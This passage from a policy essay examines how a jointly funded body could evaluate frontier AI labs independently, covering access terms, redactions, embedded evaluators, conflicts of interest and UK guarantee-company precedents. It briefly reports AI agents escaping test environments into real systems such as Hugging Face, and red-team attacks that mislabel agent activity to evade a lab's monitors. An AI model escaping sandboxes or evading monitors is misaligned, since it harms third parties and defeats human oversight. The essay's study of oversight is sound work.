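The labs could voluntarily set up an administrator as a second guarantee company with no lab among its members. This would spare the evaluators awkward conversations with their funders. But without a law or a long contract, Lab A could stop paying the administrator as easily as the tester, and the £10m would still last six months.

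## Can a lab shape findings through access, contracts and staff?

A lab that paid its full share every year could still decide much of what the evaluators learn, because it holds the model. It chooses when testing starts, which version the evaluators get, how long they keep it, which internal records they can read and what they may publish afterwards. It would have these choices even if it had no vote in the evaluation body or were not a member.

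The amount of time evaluators have with a model can by itself change the result. Suppose Lab A's next model breaks into a practice network on 2% of attempts, and the evaluators can make 100 attempts in 30 days but only ten in three days. They would have an 82% chance of seeing no break-in in ten attempts, compared with 13% in 100. Lab A could therefore make the model look safe just by handing it over late, even though everything in the evaluators' report would be true.

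Testing a model with its safeguards on can also hide a danger, because the model may refuse to attack a network it could easily break into.

Evaluators also rely on the lab to find the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This looks like an honest mistake, and preparing material for an outsider helped to correct it, but METR could hardly have asked for transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked.

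### What the labs allowed in 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, labs that share non-public information with outsiders usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The labs' safety policies also leave them plenty of discretion over when to use external parties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy as saying it will use them "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as saying it will do so "when available and feasible".

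METR publishes a good deal about its terms, which varied widely during the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

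| Assessment | What the evaluators could use | What the lab could remove | What it did remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, February–March | Non-public information, including answers to a questionnaire | METR did not need the labs' approval to publish | Some supporting context, without a marker for each omission |
| OpenAI, July–August | Six days on site, but no queries to the model involved | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work | Some material, whose importance the report describes |
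| Anthropic, October | The internal version of one risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
| Anthropic, November | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In October, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but removed nothing. In November, it removed a great deal, even though METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions. The most likely explanation is that by then METR had seen far more information that competitors would want. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

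The October review is the better test of what a veto does. Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic did not veto any of this. METR made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing Anthropic's comments, but did not alter its conclusions.

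Anthropic had a veto and still allowed a critical review to appear, which is good evidence about its conduct in that case. It is weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing and the public cannot count the reviews that a lab has blocked.

METR's review was published in full, but Anthropic released only a redacted version of the internal document under review, its *Risk Report* (2026). After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and METR could correct them only because Anthropic had shown it the omitted material.

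METR had already published an outright disagreement with Anthropic in May. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

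METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71m over six months, announced in August 2026. Even with this independent funding, the October review came out under a contract that let Anthropic block its release, although METR expected later contracts to be different.

### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access like an employee's. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitors would probably never look at it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester who could only query the model from outside would have been unlikely to find it.

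The visit to OpenAI that summer was more constrained. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. However, OpenAI agreed to extra visits when the evaluators had further questions, extending the work from a planned two days to six.

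In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. From 15 October, six METR staff had company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published the results of three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring system. The attacks had revealed several new weaknesses.

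The promises left much about publication open to dispute. Amodei proposed that a lab could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Kalkar and colleagues warned in November that tensions over publishing were already threatening the evaluators' independence.

The November assessment shows why Amodei's line is hard to draw. Its finding was about the speed of a lab's research, which is also a trade secret. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to tell readers whether they rested on hidden evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know what METR thinks and roughly how much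 evidence they are missing, but they cannot check its reasoning.

A dispute over one number illustrates how a lab's public wording can leave out useful detail. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the internal figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

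METR's disagreement became public on the same day as the assessment, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Working inside a lab also exposes evaluators to new kinds of influence. They use the lab's computers, and its security team may log what they open, so Lab A could see which problem they were pursuing long before they wrote it up. Lab staff may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluators cannot read. The evaluators may also come to like the people they share an office with. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the lab should periodically review the findings. This would help with misplaced sympathy, but those reviewers could not see the hidden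 conversations either.

### When is a redaction legitimate?

One useful test of a redaction is whether the lab would want the same passage removed if the result had been flattering. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions passes this test, because details of how a lab uses AI to speed up its research could help a rival whether the speed-up was large or small. By that reasoning, the redactions were legitimate, even though they removed so much.

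Suppose, by contrast, that during a test Lab A's model found a way out of the practice networks and reached a real company's login page, where it stopped. Lab A asks the evaluation body to delete the episode as "commercially sensitive" because no harm was done. If the model had stayed inside the practice networks, Lab A would have been happy for the body to publish that. It is therefore objecting to the result, and granting the request would be suppression. The body could protect the real company by leaving out its name and the exact route.

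To apply the test, someone has to see the report both with and without the lab's cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers a precedent, since Anthropic supplied drafts of its own report with and without redactions. The evaluation body could appoint an outside reader to compare the two versions of each report and state publicly whether the lab's cuts changed the conclusion.

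The drawback is that one more person knows the secrets, which labs have reason to worry about. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### Standard terms and what they cost

If each lab negotiates its own contract, the one with the most to hide can hold out for the worst terms. A common standard would remove some of that bargaining. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing, has one called AEF-1. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions:

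- access to the model, with open-ended queries as a minimum and its internal workings as the ideal;
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- the evaluators' freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

A guarantee company could make access terms a condition of membership, so that Lab A and Lab E signed the same contract. A contract that promised 30 days with the release version of the model, with safeguards off, would be much easier to enforce than one that promised sufficient time. However, stricter terms may put labs off joining. A private company also has no legal power to compel access, so if Lab A broke the terms, the body could expel it, but would lose its largest funder.

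Labs need some time to check a draft for factual errors and dangerous details, but a lab could block publication if the review had no deadline. A fixed review period prevents this if the body may publish when the period ends. But the review uses up testing time. If Lab A hands over its model 30 days before release and has 14 days to review the draft, the evaluators have 16 days to test the model and write the report if it is to come out by the launch. A seven-day review would leave them 23 days but would give Lab A's engineers less time to spot a mistake. A security flaw may take longer than either period to fix, in which case the body could publish its conclusion on time and hold back the technical details.

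Editorial control means that the evaluators decide the final text after hearing the lab's objections. The AI Evaluator Forum treats it as a minimum condition for embedded work. The Forum also wants evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the labs they assess, which might be difficult for a body that gets 40% of its income from Lab A. Editorial control also makes the body responsible for its mistakes, so it could not blame Lab A if it overruled the lab's objections and published something that helped an attacker.

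Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which an exit clause lets a lab block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause might bring in labs that would otherwise refuse all testing. But Lab A would use it when the findings were bad, and customers who saw only that an assessment had taken place might be reassured.

Evaluators can also report what they asked for and did not get. This takes little effort and works even if the lab has signed no agreement. Readers who know that Lab A refused access to the version without safeguards can avoid making too much of a good score. Reporting a refusal is harder when the public does not yet know about the model, because the report would reveal that it exists. METR (2026) restricts information about such models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename.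 The body could wait until the launch to report the refusal, or publish a yearly count of each lab's refusals.

### Shares in the labs

Lab A cannot own shares in the evaluation body, but the body's evaluators can own shares in Lab A.

Suppose the lead evaluator used to work at Lab A and still has £1m of its shares. If a harsh report cut the lab's value by 3%, she would lose £30,000. Relative to her wealth, her stake in the lab may be far larger than the one Lab A would have had in a tester with £10m in reserves. If she held shares in Lab B, a competitor, she would have the opposite incentive, because a damaging report on Lab A could raise their value. Directors can have the same conflicts of interest, but their legal duties on such conflicts do not bind evaluators who are not directors.

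METR's founder, Barnes, sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which she later learned was unlikely to be enforceable. Selling shares does not cancel such a clause, so the body should ask new recruits about both equity and non-disparagement agreements.

Anthropic's October terms rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. A jointly funded body would need a wider rule, because its evaluators would test five competing labs. That rule should probably exempt holdings through ordinary pension and index funds, since many of these funds own a little of Google or Microsoft.

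Shares in a private lab are often hard to sell without the lab's cooperation, and a sale may bring a tax bill. A lab that controls when former staff can sell therefore has some influence over whether they can join the evaluation body. If an evaluator cannot sell, the body can disclose her holding and keep her away from reports on any of the five labs, since the shares also give her an interest in how the lab's rivals do, but that would leave her with very little work.

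Recusal, or standing aside from a particular piece of work, is better suited to narrower ties, such as a spouse employed at Lab A. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, includes recusal among the rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. But recusal takes scarce experts off the work. If three of the body's eight network specialists had recently worked at Lab A, only five could test its model, and the other three might be the ones who understood it best. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues consider a ban on everyone with past ties to a lab impractical and put more weight on disclosure.

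### Free computing and consultancy

Testing a model thousands of times uses a lot of computing power, and labs often let evaluators use their models for free. Even METR, which refuses the labs' money, accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units in which labs measure and charge for use of their models. It uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab that withdrew them could therefore slow work unrelated to its own models.

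Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, but count credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data and funding never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing. Partial independence is still a fair description of an evaluation body that would have to stop if Lab A closed its account.

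The body could pay the normal price from its pooled funds. If the free use Lab A provides was worth £4m a year, paying for it would take 8% of the budget and return that money to a member lab. A cheaper solution is for each lab to commit its credits a year ahead and give up the right to cancel them. Neither option would stop Lab A from cutting off access to the model itself.

Consultancy creates a similar dependence on a smaller scale. An evaluator who advises a lab on security at weekends could lose that work by writing a harsh report about the lab. Apollo Research charges the organisations that commission its work, generally at market rates, but refuses payment that depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. The evaluation body could go further and ban its staff from private work for any AI lab, though it might have to pay them more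 to make up for the lost income.

### The next job

A lab can influence an evaluator without offering her anything. If she knows that Lab A hires from the evaluation body and pays twice as much, she may avoid making enemies there. Or she may decide that a reputation for finding serious flaws is the best way to get hired. The net effect on findings is hard to predict, but the body should not let them depend on her career plans.

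A cooling-off period makes an evaluator wait before taking a job at a lab she has evaluated. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so someone who had just left Lab A would also have to wait before auditing it. Making evaluators wait before joining a competitor also gives Lab A's secrets time to go out of date, which may make Lab A more willing to open its systems.

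A one-year ban on joining a lab would keep evaluators out of the best-paid work in their field, so some good candidates would never apply. The body could pay leavers their salaries during the ban. If ten people left each year on salaries of £200,000, this would cost £2m a year, or 4% of its budget. An unpaid ban would be cheaper but harder to defend, since English courts enforce such bans only as far as they are reasonable, and California, where several of the labs are based, voids most of them.

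The body could write into each evaluator's contract a ban on joining the labs for a year after a test, and pay the evaluator for the months of waiting. An agreement among the labs not to hire evaluators during that year might seem simpler, but it would be riskier because competition authorities can treat such agreements between employers as cartels.

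## How have other industry-funded companies without shares fared?

Several industries already pay a company without shares to oversee them or to run something they all depend on. Four of these companies, all guarantee companies, face some of the same pressures as the five labs' evaluation body would. Nominet runs the .uk internet domain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) handles complaints about newspapers and magazines, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on advertisements, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) reviews safety at its members' power plants. This section also covers the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE) as a contrast, because a public authority ordered its funders to pay.

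### The members' revolt at Nominet

Nominet keeps the register of .uk domain names and is funded mainly by fees on them. Most of its members are registrars, the firms that sell domain names to the public, so many of its customers also vote in its board elections.

By early 2021 some Nominet members were angry. Domain Name Wire's *Vote to shakeup Nominet passes* (2021) traces the revolt to a feeling that the company had strayed from running the .uk domain into unrelated businesses such as security and radio spectrum. A group of members forced a meeting to vote on removing five directors, including the chair and the chief executive, Russell Haworth, who resigned before the vote.

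At the meeting on 22 March, members voted by 52.74% to 47.26% to remove the other four. Nominet's *Report of Voting* (2021) gives the weighted votes and the number of members on each side.

| | Weighted votes | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For removal | 2,432,105 | 740 |
| Against removal | 2,179,477 | 632 |

A Nominet member's votes rise with the number of domain names it manages, up to a cap of 3% of the total, as Murphy (2021) explains in *Motion to fire five Nominet directors passes in tight vote*. The motion would also have passed if each member had had one vote, because 54% of the members who voted supported it. But the weighting gave the biggest firms a great deal of power over the result. The winning side led by about 253,000 votes, and a member at the cap would have held at least 138,000, so one such member could have saved the four directors by changing sides. Murphy thought a handful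 of larger registrars had swung the vote.

Nominet shows that a members' power to remove directors, like the one in section 168, can work even when more than 2,500 members have to organise themselves. But a removal may change little at first. Nominet announced that two of the four removed directors, Eleanor Bradley and Ben Hill, would keep their executive jobs, and it did not put to the vote the organisers' proposal to add two directors of their choice. Mythic Beasts, a member that backed the revolt, complained in its statement *Nominet* that the directors whom members elected were outnumbered on the board and could not achieve meaningful change. In November 2021, however, the rebels' candidates came top in the election for two board seats.

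Five labs would find a revolt like Nominet's much easier, because only three of them would need to agree, whereas Nominet's rebels had to win over hundreds of firms.

Most Nominet members don't normally vote. Turnout was 13.2% at an ordinary annual meeting (Nominet, 2016), and Nominet's *Non-Executive Director Election Result* (2025) shows 193 valid votes from 2,126 eligible members, or about 9%. The 2021 meeting was an exception, with a turnout of 53.5%. Low turnout protects a board as long as members have no strong grievance. An evaluation body could not rely on low turnout, because each lab would be watching what the body did with its model.

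The 2025 result also shows how unequal the votes would be without the cap, which reduced the total weight of the votes cast by 69%, from 2,634,942 to 817,745. Copying this rule would not be useful to the labs. Even Lab E pays 6% of the budget, so if votes followed payments, a 3% cap would give all five labs equal votes, which they already have by default.

Nominet's case is good evidence that paying members can remove a board over strategy. It does not show whether they would do so over an unwelcome report, because Nominet does not publish findings about its members' products.

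### Who writes the rules for the press?

IPSO, launched in 2014 after a public inquiry into press misconduct, judges the companies that fund it. It decides whether publishers have broken the Editors' Code, the industry's rules on matters such as accuracy and privacy. IPSO is a community interest company limited by guarantee, so it has a statutory asset lock.

The publishers have no vote in IPSO itself. Under IPSO's *Articles of Association* (2019), its only members are its 12 directors. Seven of them, including the chair, must be independent, and the other five must have senior experience in publishing. None can be a serving editor. A panel with an independent majority nominates the directors, and the board appoints them. Changing these rules requires the support of nine members, including the chair. A newspaper group that disliked a ruling therefore could not call a members' vote to remove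 the chair, whereas Lab A could at the invented body.

The publishers exert their influence through a second guarantee company, the Regulatory Funding Company, which collects their subscriptions and pays for IPSO. The company's *Articles of Association* (2022) give the publishers, as its members, one vote for every £1 of subscription when they vote by poll, and let them elect a board of up to nine directors. The board sets the yearly budget, taking IPSO's needs into account.

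The funding company also controls changes to the Editors' Code, which take three steps:

1. A committee proposes the change. Independent members can make up no more than a third of it.
2. The funding company's directors approve it. They can do so only if they see a consensus among publishers, or if 66% of the votes cast support it, with the same majority in at least two of the three sectors (national newspapers, regional newspapers and magazines).
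3. IPSO's board adopts it.

IPSO can therefore reject a new rule but cannot write one. If the evaluation body worked the same way, its board could reject a pass mark but not set its own. If the labs' votes on pass marks were proportional to their payments and approval required 66%, Lab A alone could block a stricter mark.

Paul Vickers, then chairman of IPSO's funding company, said that IPSO also could not legally change its rules "unilaterally" (Press Gazette, *Chair of IPSO funding body blasts press regulator*). IPSO needed its members' approval for the rule changes that it announced in 2016 and said had enhanced its powers (Ponsford, 2016, *Press regulator IPSO claims ‘enhanced powers’ after members approve rule changes*). The campaign group Hacked Off called the changes a damp squib.

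Some details work in IPSO's favour. IPSO's *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025), the contract that publishers sign, obliges them to hand over documents and comply with IPSO's decisions. They may not discipline a journalist for using IPSO's whistleblowing hotline appropriately. The funding company's articles require a publisher that leaves early to keep paying its subscription, a protection that the model articles lack. Normally, only the funding company's secretary, who cannot be a director or a member, knows how much each publisher pays.

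Inforrm (2014), a media law blog, still concluded that the funding company had substantial control over IPSO, noting that the secretary had discretion over subscriptions. It also found that every industry member of the new code committee had sat on the old one, for almost ten years on average.

### Does IPSO's record show steering?

The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) is the harshest recent assessment of IPSO. The panel decides whether press regulators meet the standards of a royal charter, and it wants publishers to join a regulator that does, so it has a stake in the argument. It calculates that IPSO upheld fewer than 1% of the complaints it recorded in each of the past three years. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), which argues Hacked Off's case, reports that almost a thousand complainants gave up in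 2025 and that a complaint typically takes five or six months to reach a ruling.

IPSO's annual report for 2025 instead highlights a "favourable outcome" for the complainant in 68% of investigations. The two sides are largely describing the same cases. IPSO recorded 6,284 complaints as rejected or assessed that year, investigated 364 (excluding duplicates) and upheld 53. If 68% of the 364 ended well for the complainant, that is about 250 complaints, or less than 4% of all complaints. Publishers settled most of these without a ruling.

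Neither percentage is a good measure of bias. A 2023 review by Sir Bill Jeffrey, a former civil servant, found that the vast majority of complaints fell outside IPSO's remit, according to the Transparency Project, a legal charity. An entirely independent regulator would have rejected those too. A settlement may be a full correction or something less that an exhausted complainant accepted.

More tellingly, IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for the worst misconduct. Sparkes and Chivers attribute this partly to press executives raising the threshold so that breaches must be both serious and systemic, but they believe some publishers have clearly met it anyway. IPSO's articles do use the words "serious" and "systemic". Jeffrey thought IPSO was unlikely ever to hold a standards investigation.

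IPSO may have gone twelve years without using this power because no publisher behaved badly enough, because the threshold was too high, or because IPSO was too timid. The record alone is not enough to tell which. In any case, an unused power is unlikely to deter publishers much.

Jeffrey's review is the best evidence on how the publishers' influence works. He saw "no sign of improper influence by the industry on complaints decisions", according to InPublishing, a trade magazine. But he considered the industry's "decisive say" over the scheme and its regulations, together with its ownership of the Editors' Code, a significant constraint on IPSO's independence. Publishers had little need to interfere in individual complaints because they had already helped decide what would count as a breach. An evaluation body could have the same problem if its staff tested every model honestly but the labs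 had set the pass mark.

On its website, IPSO describes its funder as an "arms-length body with no say in how the organisation is run" (IPSO's *What we do*). That may be true of daily management, but it leaves out the funding company's power over the budget and the code.

IPSO's funding has become more predictable. The 2016 deal gave it £10m over four years, and in September 2024 it announced a settlement that protects its funding in real terms for another five (Russell, 2024, *Media regulator announces new five-year funding settlement*). Publishers would therefore find it harder to respond to a ruling by cutting IPSO's funding the following year. Jeffrey had wanted a firm contract for five-year funding because the funding company's constitution did not require it. The next negotiation may fall to Jenny Watson, whom IPSO appointed in 2026 to succeed Lord Faulks as chair.

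### A levy without names

The ASA also separates the people who judge from the people who collect the money, and it goes further by hiding who has paid. Since 1975, advertisers outside broadcasting have paid a voluntary levy of 0.1% on the display advertising they buy. The advertiser's media agency adds the levy to its invoice and passes the money to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof) every quarter. A sister company, Basbof, does the same for broadcast advertising. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the ASA nor the two levy bodies know which advertisers pay.

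An advertiser that spent £10m a year on such campaigns would contribute £10,000. If it stopped paying because the ASA had banned one of its posters, the ASA would not know, and the loss would be too small to matter. Anonymity stops the adjudicators from favouring a large payer, and collecting small payments from many advertisers limits the damage any one of them can do by leaving.

The labs could meet neither condition. A fund could hide which lab made each of the five payments, but if £20m failed to arrive, everyone would know Lab A had not paid.

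The ASA's funding has also become less anonymous. The ASA's *2025 Financial Report* lists contributions from online platforms, search advertisers and teleshopping companies alongside the levy, as well as income from an agreement with Ofcom, the communications regulator. There are only a few very large platforms, so the ASA would presumably notice if one withdrew. As advertising moves online, the ASA may come to depend more on companies that can threaten to withdraw.

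The composition of the ASA's board limits the industry's influence in a different way. Under the ASA's *Articles of Association*, the company's 13 members are also its only directors. Nine of them, including the chair, must have had no significant career in advertising, and the other four come from the industry. The directors decide the cases themselves, and the chair votes only to break a tie, so if everyone else takes part, the four industry directors face eight independent ones. The minutes record the result but not how each director voted, which makes it harder for an advertiser to hold a ruling against a particular director.

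The ASA's articles also cover conflicts of interest that article 14 of the model articles might not cover at the evaluation body. They bar a director from voting on a ruling if she has a material interest that may conflict with the matter, even if the matter involves no transaction with the company. Under the same wording, Lab A's head of security could not vote on publishing the report about Lab A's model.

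IPSO's articles, by contrast, let a director with ties to a publisher vote on decisions that affect the whole industry, because they do not treat such ties alone as a conflict of interest. If the evaluation body copied that rule, the labs' nominees could all vote on a common pass mark. This would avoid disqualifying the whole board, but it would also let the labs shape the standard that matters most to them.

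The levy bodies, Asbof and Basbof, have one important power over the ASA. They jointly appoint its chair, after consulting the government, Ofcom, the Advertising Association and normally the current chair. The chair then appoints all the other members and can remove any of them at any time by written notice. Companies House's *Advertising Standards Authority Limited (The)* lists Asbof, itself a guarantee company, as the ASA's only person with significant control.

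The levy bodies cannot dismiss the chair unless the ASA's members agree, and they would have to consult the government and Ofcom again. A chair who angered the advertisers would be fairly safe until the end of the term but might not be reappointed. The labs would have much more control over their chair than the levy bodies have over the ASA's.

Advertisers also write the code that the ASA enforces, through a separate guarantee company called the Committee of Advertising Practice. Ofcom, which has legal powers over broadcasters, shares the regulation of broadcast advertising with the ASA. In February 2026, Ofcom's *Communications with ASA, Asbof and Basbof*, a reply to a freedom of information request, referred to a statement renewing the arrangement. SAFA's founders, by contrast, were going ahead without a public supervisor.

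### Nine banks under orders

OBIE's funders had to pay for it. Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies, such as budgeting apps. The established banks had little commercial reason to hurry, since it would help their competitors, so the CMA, the UK's competition authority, ordered it. In 2017 the nine largest retail banks in Britain and Northern Ireland set up OBIE to build the system, according to the CMA's *Update on Open Banking*.

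The order made the project possible despite its funders' mixed interests. By 2022, open banking had more than five million users in the UK, and over 300 service providers had joined OBIE's directory, according to the CMA's *Report of the Open Banking Lessons Learned Review*. No bank could stop the work by leaving, which Lab A could threaten to do.

But OBIE was badly run. After a complaint, Alison White, an experienced non-executive director, began an independent investigation in September 2020. Financial Institutions News summarises the findings of her report, *Investigation of Open Banking Limited* (White, 2021), as a culture of bullying and harassment to which a lack of proper corporate governance had directly contributed. Imran Gulamhuseinwala was both OBIE's chair and the trustee responsible for carrying out the CMA's order. The CMA's review records the conclusion that he had not ensured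 that OBIE was properly managed, and that the managers were not solely at fault.

Gulamhuseinwala resigned, and Open Banking announced that Charlotte Crosswell had replaced him in both roles. In 2022 the CMA consulted OBIE and the banks and then changed the rules on OBIE's composition, governance, budget and funding. The CMA's *Updated governance arrangements for Open Banking* describes the changes as a response to White's recommendations.

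White's findings were about how people ran OBIE and treated its staff, not about banks steering its technical standards. They are still relevant to the labs' evaluation body, because evaluators who are afraid of their managers may also be afraid to report an awkward result. Founders who think only about protecting the chair from the labs could create a chair whom nobody can hold to account. A public authority could step in and rewrite the rules at OBIE, but a private evaluation body might have no one to do that if its members had given up their power to remove directors.

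### Nuclear reviews that stay private

Of the five bodies, WANO does the work most like testing a lab's unreleased model. The world's nuclear operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and they remain its members. WANO's *Company Information* confirms that it is a guarantee company registered in England and Wales.

In a WANO peer review, staff from other operators visit a plant, watch how people work and report on its strengths and what needs to improve. Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. WANO now also checks performance data every quarter. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that this monitoring covered more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025. The monitoring helps WANO spot a plant in decline between visits and offer support.

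The public cannot read the results. According to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), they are on a members' website, so even a company preparing to open its first reactor cannot see them if it has not yet joined. The guideline contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's similar OSART missions. Once the restrictions on an OSART report end, its results go into a database that people in the nuclear industry can ask to see.

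World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* describes discretion and trust as vital, because WANO's reviewers come from other companies. Plant managers have a reason to hide mistakes they expect to read about in the newspaper, but may point them out if they expect private advice. AI labs might likewise show a confidential reviewer things they would keep from one who publishes.

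The drawback of keeping WANO's reviews confidential is that outsiders cannot judge their quality or tell a lenient review from a severe one. The lack of a public scandal over biased WANO reports is therefore very weak evidence that the reports are unbiased.

WANO also has two advantages that the labs' body would lack. Nuclear operators answer to national regulators, which can shut a plant down, so the public does not depend on WANO alone. Operators in different countries also seldom compete for the same customers, so they have little reason to exploit each other's secrets, and they have good reason to help a weak plant because an accident there can turn voters against all of them. Competing AI labs would be much less willing to let each other's engineers inspect their unreleased models.

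The operators also supply WANO's leadership. Companies House's *World Association of Nuclear Operators* shows that Cosmin Ghita, of the Romanian operator Nuclearelectrica, left the board at the end of 2024 and that Mohamed Al Hammadi, of the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company, joined the next day. WANO adopted new articles in October 2024. Industry control is less troubling in a body that advises its members privately than it would be in one that tells the public whether their products are safe.

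### What can five cases show?

| Body | Members | Who pays | Who chooses the board | Industry's main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominet | Mostly domain registrars | Registrars, through fees | Members elect a minority | Votes to remove directors |
| IPSO | Its 12 directors | Publishers, through a funding company | A panel nominates and the board appoints | Control of the budget and the code |
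| ASA | Its 13 directors | Advertisers, through a levy, and online platforms | The levy bodies choose the chair, who chooses the rest | Choice of the chair; writing the code |
| WANO | Nuclear operators | Nuclear operators | Directors include operators' executives | Control of access and of the results |
| OBIE (contrast) | Set up by nine banks | The nine banks, under a CMA order | Led by a trustee who was also chair | Could not withhold the money |

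These five bodies are well-known cases with plenty of public records, not a random sample, and some are well known because something went wrong. A company that quietly dropped awkward investigations would leave few records, so it would probably not be on the list. A company that did its job without fuss might also be missing, so it is unclear whether the list makes such companies look better or worse than they are.

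The set is also far too small to give a success rate. Even if half of all guarantee companies were steered, a random sample of four would include no steered companies one time in 16. The table also contains no comparable companies with shares, so it cannot show whether the guarantee form made any of these bodies more independent.

IPSO and the ASA are both guarantee companies with an independent majority on the board, a separate body to collect the money and a code that the industry writes. But IPSO regulates journalism, where tough enforcement can threaten free speech, while the ASA regulates advertising. Ofcom also backs the ASA on broadcast advertising. Any difference in their records could come from what they regulate or from Ofcom's backing, rather than from the anonymous levy or the way they choose their chairs.

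Although these cases are few, Nominet is enough to disprove the idea that directors of a company without shares are safe from their funders. IPSO and the ASA show that a guarantee company can take an industry's money without making the funders members, so the legal form does not require the invented body to give the labs votes. IPSO also shows that funders with no vote in a regulator can still control its rules.

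The five cases don't show how a company fares when it depends, as the invented body would, on voluntary payments from five companies, one of which supplies 40% of the budget. OBIE is the only one with nearly as few funders, and those funders had to pay.

The other gap is that none of these five bodies has had both to get permission for access and to publish bad news about what it found. An evaluation body would have to do both when it examined a lab's unreleased model. IPSO and the ASA publish their rulings, but they mostly judge articles and advertisements that anyone can already see. WANO needs its members to let reviewers into their plants, and it keeps the reviewers' findings from the public.

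## Which added rules would protect the findings?

An evaluation body that depends on the labs' permission to test their AI systems and publishes its findings needs rules that the model articles lack. The most important are the rules on who can vote. A guarantee company must have at least one member, but the law does not require that member to be a lab or to pay anything beyond the guarantee.

### Who should be a member?

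| Members | Who can remove a director | Who can rewrite the articles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five labs | Any three labs | Any four labs | The board answers to the companies it tests |
| Outside organisations, while the labs only pay | A majority of the outsiders | Three-quarters of the outsiders | The outsiders may lose interest |
| The independent directors | A majority of the directors | Three-quarters of the directors | The board answers to itself |
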